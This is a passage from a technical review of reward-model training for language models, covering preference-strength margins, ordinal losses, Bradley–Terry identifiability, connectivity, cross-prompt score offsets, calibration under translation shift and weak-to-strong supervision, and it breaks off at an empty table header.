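People disagree about how strong a preference is for much the same reason that they disagree about ratings: one annotator's "much better" is another's "better". Chittepu and colleagues propose to solve this by comparison again. They show the annotator two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and ask which is stronger. The prompts may differ. If A over B is the stronger preference, the true gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, so the weaker pair's gap can serve as the target margin for the stronger pair:

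$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}})$$

Training treats $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number and adjusts only the stronger pair, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by putting the weaker pair in the wrong order. If the stronger pair's gap is 2 and the weaker pair's is 1.5, the slope of the loss with respect to the stronger pair's gap is −0.38, compared with −0.12 for the plain loss. The margins were unstable when computed with the model being trained, so the researchers capped them and used a copy of the model that changes more slowly to compute them.

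They tested the idea in DPO. In the main experiment no annotator compared preferences. The researchers took machine-made scores from UltraFeedback and called a preference stronger if its two scores were further apart. They then chose the comparisons in two ways. Balanced sampling makes each preference the stronger one equally often, by pairing it with two weaker ones. Random sampling pairs preferences by chance, so strong preferences win more of the comparisons and receive more of the training. (The paper calls balanced sampling "iterative".)

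The table shows pairwise accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six runs. The two columns on the right come from a smaller experiment with 5,000 preferences, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger.

| Training | UltraFeedback test | RewardBench | UltraFeedback test, GPT-judged | RewardBench, GPT-judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15 | 75.46 | 62.84 | 73.05 |
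| Margin from the scores | 71.85 | 77.45 | 61.33 | 73.77 |
| Scaled by the scores | 72.05 | 77.13 | 64.02 | 73.51 |
| Compared preferences, balanced | 79.97 | 76.73 | – | – |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.09 | 78.87 | 62.98 | 73.57 |

Balanced sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points on test pairs like those in training, but by only 1.3 points on RewardBench, where accuracy on reasoning fell from 75.9% to 69.8%. Most of the gain on UltraFeedback came from pairs with nearly equal scores, and balanced sampling did worse on pairs with large score differences. The model may have learned how UltraFeedback's machine judges choose between responses with nearly equal scores, which would help little on other data.

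Random sampling had the opposite result, with no gain on UltraFeedback and a 3.4-point gain on RewardBench. Choosing between the two methods by their UltraFeedback scores would have favored the one that did worse on RewardBench. But the RewardBench gain didn't appear in the smaller experiment with GPT-4.1-mini's judgements, where every method scored between 73.05% and 73.77%, a spread not much larger than the error bars.

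The results are more favourable when the trained policies' responses are compared. With GPT-4.1-mini's judgements used in training, the randomly sampled version beat plain DPO on 62.2% of prompts, and the version with margins taken from the scores did so on 56.9%. But the judge was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, so it shares a source with the training data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an outside judge and corrects for length, the win rates were 11.1% for the randomly sampled version and 10.4% for the other, with error bars of more than a percentage point.

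The table also compares two hand-set forms, margins and scaling. In the main experiment, each added about 2 points on RewardBench and less than 1 on UltraFeedback, so knowing the strength of a preference helped more on unfamiliar data. Neither form was clearly more accurate, but margins produced the better policy, which beat plain DPO on 61.3% of prompts, compared with 53.7% for scaling.

### Taking the margin from the model

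Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, do without strength labels altogether. Their reward model judges how well a chatbot plays a character, and it keeps the layer that predicts text alongside the layer that outputs a score. The margin, which they call the act-adaptive margin, is

$$M = \log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model's own text layer gives to a response. If that layer finds the chosen reply much more likely than the rejected one, $M$ is large and training pushes for a wide gap. If it finds the rejected reply more likely, $M$ is negative and the push is weak. This discounts labels that disagree with the language model, which helps if the label is wrong and hurts if the language model is. The formula also adds up log-probabilities over every word, and long replies usually have lower totals, so a chosen reply may get a smaller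 margin just for being longer.

Rearranging the loss suggests another reason why it might work. Subtracting $M$ from the gap gives

$$\Delta - M = \big[s(y_c) - \log p(y_c)\big] - \big[s(y_r) - \log p(y_r)\big]$$

This is the plain loss applied to $s - \log p$. If training makes $s - \log p$ match people's preferences, then $s$, the score used after training, equals that preference plus the reply's log-probability under the language model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding this log-probability to the score. Ranking replies by their probability alone would help test this.

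One model assesses consistency with the character's background, and another assesses how engaging the character is. Each was trained on fewer than 5,000 pairs labelled by experts, and tested both on characters from the training data and on new ones. The figures are percentages of agreement with human choices.

| Training | Consistency, seen characters | Consistency, new characters | Appeal, seen characters | Appeal, new characters |
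|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Margin only | 67.4 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Margin and continued text training | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |

The margin still improves results on new characters, by about 12 points for consistency and 6 for appeal. Continued training on the chosen replies, which keeps the text layer working, helps considerably on seen characters but hardly at all on new ones. The plain loss is a weak baseline, since it does little better than chance on new characters. The shift is also narrow, because the new characters come from the same collection of dialogues.

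### A probability model for graded answers

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin and scaled losses match no model of how people choose a grade, and that somebody has to guess the values of $m$. For example, if we read the margin formula as a probability, two responses with equal scores each have a 4.7% chance of winning when $m$ is 3, so their chances add up to 9.5% instead of 100%.

Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the line of possible score gaps into bands, one for each grade, and learns the thresholds between them. The probability of a grade whose band runs from $\zeta_a$ to $\zeta_b$ is

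$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_b - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_a - \Delta)$$

and training minimises $-\log P$ for the grade the annotator gave. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with the same values below zero for preferences in the other direction. If A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that 12% of annotators call A much better, 26% better and 24% slightly better, while 20% see no difference and 18% prefer B. The missing probability in the margin formula belongs to these weaker and opposite answers.

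For the top grade, the band has no upper end and the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\Delta - \zeta)$, which is the margin loss with a learned margin. For the lower grades, training narrows a gap that is too wide for the grade, which neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss does. With these thresholds, the loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a gap of 1, where it is 1.41, and rises to 2.24 at a gap of 3.

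If every pair falls in the right band, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss, so both could grow without limit. A penalty on large thresholds prevents this and fixes the scale of the scores.

The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with graded preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and style differences. They also included soft labels, which treat a grade as a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference, and use it in RankNet's loss for uncertain labels. Averaging their six results on each benchmark gives these accuracies.

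| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal, same thresholds in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds for each direction | 75.1 | 60.1 |

The ordinal method with matching thresholds led by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench, and it had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Both benchmarks differ from the training data, so some of the advantage seems to carry over to new data. But each result comes from a single run, and the runs vary a lot. Allowing separate thresholds adds three parameters to a model with billions, yet it lowered accuracy by more than 3 points on both benchmarks. The comparison also leaves out the plain loss, so we can't tell how much the grades themselves help.

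In a separate test on RewardBench, the ordinal model ordered 282 pairs wrongly, and the model trained with the plain loss ordered 433 wrongly. The average score gap in the wrongly ordered pairs was 87% smaller for the ordinal model (0.50, against 3.83), which Afsharrad and colleagues take as a sign of better calibration. Most of that difference could be due to scale. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, and dividing all the plain model's scores by seven would shrink its gaps about as much without correcting the order of any pair. A fair comparison would divide each model's average gap in wrongly ordered pairs by its typical gap in correctly ordered ones.

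The ordinal model can also predict the grade. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, its prediction was within one grade 72.5% of the time. For comparison, the researchers fitted thresholds to margin, scaled and soft-label models that were already trained, and the best of these reached 48.7%. The test pairs resemble the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the model predicts grades on unfamiliar prompts.

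To test resistance to bad labels, the researchers moved grades up or down by one step at random. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6% with every grade moved, against 84.3% with clean labels. A one-step move can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can't reverse a preference, so this shows that the method tolerates errors in strength. Replacing grades with random ones does reverse some preferences, and accuracy fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the grades replaced and to 75.7% with half. Without the same test on the other losses, it's unclear whether the ordinal method is more resistant to bad labels than they are.

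*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades the responses instead of the comparisons. Its model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. Training raises the probability that the chosen response's rating exceeds the rejected one's, and it needs no labels for the strength of the preference. For example, a response that is equally likely to deserve a 7 or a 9 has a 50% chance of beating one that is certain to deserve an 8. A single score per response could not distinguish the two.

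Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek, though the models differ in more than their losses. The ordinal model scored much higher on RewardBench and RMB, but 4.4 and 0.6 points lower on the two parts of PPE. Adding labels that marked responses as good, normal or bad changed the four-benchmark average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size.

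## What pairwise training can and cannot recover

Many preference datasets record only which item won. A large set of comparisons still shows how strongly people agree on each pair, because some pairs split 55 to 45 and others 90 to 10. The loss partly determines whether the trained scores keep this information.

### The best gap for one pair

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A to B and the rest prefer B. If the model puts A ahead by $\Delta$, the average logistic loss is

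$$p \log(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + (1-p)\log(1 + e^{\Delta})$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which gives

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap between the scores of A and B is the log-odds that a person prefers A. It is 0.20 when 55% of people prefer A and 2.20 when 90% do, so a larger gap means that more people agree.

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, and let the gap $\Delta$ be A's score minus B's. With margin $m$, the average hinge loss is $m - (2p-1)\Delta$ for gaps between $-m$ and $m$. If most people prefer A, this loss falls steadily as the gap increases to $m$. Past $m$, the majority's choices add nothing to the loss while the minority's keep adding more, so the average rises. The average loss is therefore lowest at a gap of $m$, whether 55% or 90% of people prefer A.

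| Share who prefer A | Best gap, logistic | Best gap, hinge with m = 1 | Hinge slope below the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 100% | no finite value | 1 or more | −1 |

With the hinge loss, the strength of agreement affects only the slope. The loss pulls the 90% pair towards its target eight times as hard as the 55% pair, but the target score difference is the same for both. When several pairs share items, these pulls can conflict, and stronger ones can completely override a weak one.

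### How the hinge loss can tie unequal items

Gao and Zhou (2012) proved in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that minimizing the pairwise hinge loss can produce the wrong ranking even with unlimited data. In their setting, each item is relevant with some probability, and every comparison places a relevant item above an irrelevant one. The best ranking sorts items by their probability of being relevant. The hinge loss is inconsistent, meaning that minimizing its average does not always minimize the share of misordered pairs.

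Three items are enough for the proof. With $m = 1$, the loss on any single pair is lowest when the two scores differ by exactly 1. But if item 3 scores 1 above item 2, and item 2 scores 1 above item 1, then item 3 scores 2 above item 1. No set of scores can minimize the loss on all three pairs at once, so the scores with the lowest total loss are a compromise between them.

Suppose the three items are relevant 40%, 50% and 70% of the time, which meets the proof's conditions. If we draw labels 100 times for each pair and keep only the draws in which exactly one item is relevant, we expect these counts.

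| Pair | More relevant item wins | Less relevant item wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 against 2 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 12 |

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 put the items in the right order, with a total hinge loss of 106. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 tie the first two items, but the total is lower, at 104. From the tie, either lowering item 1 or raising item 2 reduces the loss on their own pair by 10 per point (30 − 20). But lowering item 1 widens its gap to item 3 past the target, which adds 12 per point, and raising item 2 narrows its gap to item 3, which adds 20. The tie is therefore the optimum, although item 2 wins 60% of its comparisons with item 1.

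These preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores of about −0.41, 0 and 0.85, and minimizing the logistic loss would recover those scores.

Gao and Zhou also show that a loss succeeds if it is convex and differentiable, never rises as the gap widens, and has a negative slope at a gap of zero. The logistic loss, the exponential loss $e^{-\Delta}$ and the squared hinge $\max(0, 1-\Delta)^2$ all meet these conditions.

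The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the scores that minimize the loss place an item level with or below a less relevant one. At that minimum, the upward and downward pushes on each item's score must cancel. But the more relevant item wins more often and loses less often against every other item, so the net upward push on it must be stronger than the push on the less relevant item, and the two can't both be zero. This argument fails for the hinge loss because its slope jumps at the target, so an item can get stuck at that corner. Rounding off the corner, however slightly, makes the loss consistent, although very narrow rounding may leave items 1 and 2 barely apart.

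For the logistic loss, Gao and Zhou also bound the ranking error when training stops short of the minimum. The share of misordered pairs exceeds the lowest possible share by at most twice the square root of the excess loss. For example, if the average loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum, the share of misordered pairs is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible.

The hinge loss is consistent when labels contain no noise, meaning that each item is either always relevant or never relevant. Human preferences are rarely this clear-cut, but the inconsistency seems to matter little in practice. Lyu and Ying (2018), in *A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC*, note that support vector machines often rank well although their hinge loss is inconsistent in theory, and that the theory omits other terms in real training objectives, such as penalties on large weights. The half-point difference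 between the hinge and logistic losses in *Skywork-Reward* also suggests a small effect.

### Preferences that no single score can hold

The logistic loss can recover the right scores only if such scores exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when they do. Instead of assuming a Bradley–Terry model, they start from the data. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, let $n_{AB}$ be the number of comparisons that A won against B, and $n_{BA}$ the number that B won. The share that A wins is

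$$\omega = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_{AB} + n_{BA}}$$

Bradley–Terry scores reproduce all these shares exactly if, and only if, some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{n_{AB}}{n_{BA}} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

for every pair in the data. The score is then $\log h$. The left side is the odds that A wins, so the condition means that odds multiply along a chain. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1. If 75% also prefer B to C, the odds of A over C have to be 9 to 1, or 90%. Suppose that only 75% prefer A to C. The order of the three is still obvious, but no set of scores matches all three percentages.

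When preferences form a cycle, the scores cannot even match the majority preference on every pair. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy $s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A)$, which is impossible. A group can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent. If one person ranks the items A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the logistic loss is lowest when the items have equal scores. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, however much data it has, although 67% of the group agree on each pair.

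Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a fit. If the winner and the loser come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, for each prompt, the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model with the score

$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

This happens, for example, when a strong language model writes every chosen response and a weak one writes every rejected response. A score that fits these pairs perfectly can still be a poor one, because it measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write the response. It therefore rewards all the strong model's habits, including bad ones.

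When a pair is made by editing a bad response into a better one, the two responses are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for such pairs. The model can still fit them, because independence is sufficient for a fit but not necessary.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

If no scores fit, training still produces some. To find out which, Pukdee and colleagues group the two possible outcomes of each pair. The pair then contributes its frequency in the data times the average logistic loss from the start of this section, with $p = \omega$. That average splits into two parts. One comes from disagreement between people, and no score can change it. The other depends on the probability $q$ that the model gives to the same preference:

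$$D_{\text{KL}}(\omega \,\|\, q) = \omega \log\frac{\omega}{q} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-q}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q = \omega$ and grows as the two move apart. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from people's preferences, where each pair is weighted by how often people compared it and pairs that nobody compared have no weight.

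The weights can matter a lot. Suppose the cycle still has 67% agreement on each pair, but the data contain ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. The loss is now lowest with A about 0.59 ahead of B and C halfway between them. The model predicts that 64% of people prefer A to B, close to the true 67%. It predicts 43% for both B over C and C over A, so it gets both pairs in the wrong order. Its pairwise accuracy is 61% on the training mix but 44%, worse than guessing, on a test set with the same items and preferences in which all three pairs are equally common.

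Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial sets of preferences, one that fits a Bradley–Terry model and one that doesn't. Both sets have the same closest Bradley–Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons, training came near those scores in both cases, with typical errors of 0.10 for the first set and 0.07 for the second. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. According to the theory, only the first set's probability error can reach zero, but both were still falling slightly at the largest sample size, so the experiment doesn't show where they would level off.

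### True gaps and connectivity

With a limited number of comparisons, the trained scores also contain errors. A model still orders a pair correctly if its error in the score gap is smaller than the true gap. An error of 0.5 cannot reverse a pair with a true gap of 2, but it can reverse a pair with a gap of 0.2. Accuracy therefore depends on both the size of the errors and the true gaps in the test pairs.

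The errors depend on how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. Pukdee and colleagues call this connectivity and define it as

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scores that the model could represent. The numerator measures how much their gaps differ on the training pairs, and the denominator measures how differently they score the test responses to each prompt. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is near zero, the model could represent two scores that are nearly indistinguishable on the training data but differ on the test data.

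In the first pair of the earlier worked example, the preferred response was higher by 1 on both correctness and length, so scoring by correctness alone or by length alone gives the same gap of 1. If every training pair looked like this, connectivity would be zero for any test set in which correctness and length vary separately. Adding pairs in which the more correct response is shorter raises connectivity above zero.

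For a linear score, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how features vary in the training pairs and in the test responses. Computing it requires the responses but not the labels, so a team could in principle check a set of pairs before paying anyone to judge them.

The two influences meet in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with high probability for any threshold $k$:

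$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}$$

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true gap $\Delta^*$ is at least $k$. In the second, $D$ is a constant, and $\text{Comp}$ shrinks with more training data and grows with the model's flexibility. Halving the connectivity doubles the penalty. This version of the bound assumes that preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the true score. It helps identify what improves accuracy, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a particular model.

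In experiments with 16 artificial items, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order raised accuracy when there were few comparisons, mostly on the pairs whose scores had been closest. Using very weak or very strong responses as losers lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to raise connectivity helped only when the true gaps were already large, because even small errors reverse the order when gaps are tiny.

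### Transfer between four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then measured connectivity on real data. They trained only a linear layer on top of the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from one dataset at a time. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four scores on the same UltraFeedback test set and averaged the results over five runs.

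| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with high connectivity gave the two highest accuracies. SHP did better than both safety datasets despite its smaller gaps, so gap size alone can't explain the results. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity explains differences that gap size does not, and that UltraFeedback came first because it has both high connectivity and large gaps.

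Four datasets are too few to establish this. If connectivity were unrelated to accuracy, the two datasets with the highest connectivity would still have the highest accuracy one time in six. Within each half of the table, the dataset with higher connectivity has lower accuracy. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy, and SHP has more connectivity than UltraFeedback but lower accuracy. Repeating each run five times makes the individual figures more precise but doesn't add datasets. The four datasets also differ in subject, response style and who labelled them, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

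The table also doesn't match the theory, because it gives the gaps that each model learned, while the bound refers to the true gaps in the test pairs, which are the same for all four models. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so 82.2% measures agreement with that model, not with people. A stronger test would take many subsets of a single dataset, with different connectivity but the same annotators and subject, and predict their order before training.

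### Scores from different prompts

Everything so far concerns responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount $c(x)$ to all the scores under prompt $x$ leaves each gap unchanged:

$$\big[s(x,y_c) + c(x)\big] - \big[s(x,y_r) + c(x)\big] = s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)$$

The pairwise loss, pairwise accuracy and the result of best-of-n selection are the same for every choice of the offset $c(x)$. Suppose two answers about cooking score 5 and 4, and two about tax score 2 and 1. Adding 5 to the tax scores gives 7 and 6, which fits the comparisons equally well. But if somebody keeps the two highest-scoring of the four answers as training data, they keep both cooking answers under the original scores and both tax answers under the new ones.

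The loss doesn't determine these offsets, but a trained network still produces particular ones, and they could carry information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* with 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which each prompt has four responses and one annotator rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the responses, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and averaged those responses' human ratings.

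Six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters selected sets with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. To find out how much the offsets contributed, the researchers had two small language models write twelve other responses to each prompt, then subtracted their average score from the scores of the original four. The subtraction preserves the order within every prompt, but all six models selected worse sets after it.

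| Reward model | Trained on | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | ratings | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | −0.066 |

The offsets were therefore useful, even in the three models trained on pairs. One possible reason is that a network computes every score with the same weights, whatever the prompt. If it has learned that clear answers beat muddled ones, it will tend to give high scores to all four responses when all four are clear.

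Offsets can be useful even when they are poor. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each model's shortfall from the ideal selection into two parts. Misordering responses within prompts accounted for 0.035 to 0.055 rating points, and selecting too many responses from some prompts and too few from others accounted for 0.36 to 0.48. Nearly all the room for improvement was in comparing responses between prompts, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

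On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the average human rating hardly varied from prompt to prompt, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts. This also makes fixed score cut-offs risky. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

A model can learn the offsets directly from ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on HelpSteer with a squared-error loss that has two parts. One part compares responses within a prompt, and the other matches the prompt's average score to its average rating. They trained with the correct averages, with averages shuffled between prompts, and without the second part. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, using the correct averages improved the selected set by 0.118 points over leaving them out and by 0.111 over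 shuffling them. The version without averages had the highest pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%, so choosing by pairwise accuracy would have led to a worse model for this job.

In a similar experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, the version with correct averages beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training by 0.180 points. It beat the version without them by 0.060 points, so the averages explain only part of the gain. The rest may reflect other differences, such as learning from the size of the ratings instead of only from which response won.

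It's also unclear how much the better selections help. The researchers trained policies on data selected with and without the offsets and found no difference in the results.

### When the right order is enough

Some uses of preference scores don't need the strength of agreement or the offset of each prompt, so losing this information doesn't affect them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. It is used to find good responses, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true score ranks responses in the same order.

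This argument fully covers best-of-n selection, but not methods that maximise an average score, which include most reinforcement learning. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1, and another's score 0 half the time and 3 half the time. The second policy has the higher average, 1.5. Taking the square root of every score keeps the responses in order, but the averages become 1 and 0.87, so the first policy now has the higher average. The size of the gaps between scores also affects the balance between the score and the penalty for moving away from the original policy.

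The Bradley–Terry loss is optional if only the order of the responses matters. Sun and colleagues compared it with a plain classifier that sees one response at a time and learns to predict whether that response won its comparison. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models, they judged each method by the quality of the response it scored highest out of 500. The classifier generally did better, but Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

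*Skywork-Reward* found the opposite: a similar pointwise loss did far worse than the pairwise ones. But the set-ups differ. The Skywork team trained a full language model on a curated dataset, while Sun and colleagues trained small models on fixed representations of the text. Sun and colleagues also used a reward model in place of both the annotators and the final judge, and added errors according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The Bradley–Terry assumption was therefore correct in their runs, so the Bradley–Terry model's weaker results must have another cause, perhaps that most responses appear in only one comparison.

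Sun and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons between responses to different prompts. These models were better than those trained on the usual same-prompt comparisons, particularly when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. In one test, they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Training on these pairs often produced scores that were little use for selecting responses, and comparisons across prompts improved the scores substantially. Two random responses to the same prompt were, on average, about as close in quality as these pairs, so the problem is probably common.

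Such comparisons would also determine the offsets, because the score gap between responses to prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ includes $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$. With enough links between prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain undetermined. However, the labels are difficult to get. A reward model can compare a recipe with advice on a tax return by subtracting two numbers, but the study did not test whether people can compare them reliably.

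## Accuracy and calibration on new prompts and responses

Translation is a simple test of input shift because it changes the words of a pair but should not change which response is better. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using one small reward model trained to compare English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts (the posts to summarise), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

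| Prompt | Response | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced, inserted and deleted words at random. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than they expected. A model that can pick the better summary without a readable post must rely mostly on the summaries. That works as long as the better-written summary is usually the preferred one, but it would fail on a fluent summary of something that isn't in the post.

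### Overconfidence on moderately unfamiliar responses

The last column of the table measures how badly calibrated the model is. For each pair, the model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own choice, $\sigma(|\Delta|)$. LeVine and colleagues sort the pairs into ten bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big|$$

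Here $n_m$ of the $N$ pairs fall in bin $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence, and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share the model orders correctly. If a bin has 100 pairs with an average confidence of 80% and the model orders 65 of them correctly, the bin is off by 15 percentage points.

As LeVine and colleagues scrambled more of the words in the responses, the model's accuracy fell first while its confidence stayed high. With heavier scrambling, its confidence fell too, and it became better calibrated than on clean English. Better calibration does not imply better judgment, since a model that gives every pair 50% and gets half of them right has no calibration error. Overconfidence was worst for moderately unfamiliar responses, which still produced wide score gaps even though those gaps were no longer a reliable guide to which response was better. The translated responses fall in this range,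 with results close to those for a 15% chance of changing each word.

These results come from one small model on one task. The researchers say their word changes don't represent any real shift, and that the original labels may not hold for badly scrambled text. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from mistakes made by the translation software.

Calibration is easy to correct if labelled pairs from the new data are available. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary user conversations, fits two parameters on half of a benchmark's pairs and gets a calibration error below 3% on the other half. Keeping only the pairs with a score gap above 0.2, about half of them, raises accuracy to 87%. Both halves come from the same benchmark, so the correction might not hold under a further shift.

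*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer to testing a judge under distribution shift. It trains a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on its judge's estimates of the probability that an answer is correct, and compares those estimates with an answer key during training. The policy's answers kept changing, but over 100 training steps the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The judge scores single answers to questions with a known solution, which is probably easier than predicting preferences between two acceptable responses.

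### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Without new labels, a developer might at least want to know which pairs are unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score, a method from image classification:

$$E = -\log\big(e^{s(x,y_1)} + e^{s(x,y_2)}\big)$$

This is roughly the higher of the two scores with its sign reversed, so the method flags pairs in which both responses score low. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can be used when the training data and weights are secret.

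The energy score detected translated text moderately well. Given one translated pair and one original pair, it identified the translated one 63% of the time when only the prompt was translated, 73% when only the responses were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the score misclassified 60% to 72% of the other.

The detector may be unreliable because $E$ changes with the prompt offset, which pairwise training leaves undetermined. It may also classify two bad responses as unfamiliar when they are not.

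### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Developers often train a reward model on one preference dataset and use it on data that others collected. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured the resulting loss of performance with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The datasets in each group differ a great deal. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (word pieces) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3's preferences come from several people per pair, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. Switching datasets therefore changes both the inputs and the preferences, and the study can't separate the two effects.

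Its main subject is weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The researchers split each training set in half and trained a small teacher on the first half, using the dataset's own labels, called gold labels. For each pair in the second half, the teacher then estimated the probability that response A beats response B. The researchers trained a large student on these probabilities with RankNet's loss for uncertain labels, written $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}$ below. For comparison, they also trained the same large model on gold labels. The students had 8 billion parameters, and the teachers had 1 billion for Llama and 1.7 billion for Qwen.

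The table gives pairwise accuracy averaged over three runs, with Llama first and Qwen second. The last column adds a method called anchoring, explained below.

| Trained on | Tested on | Small teacher | Large, gold labels | Large, weak labels | Large, weak labels and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
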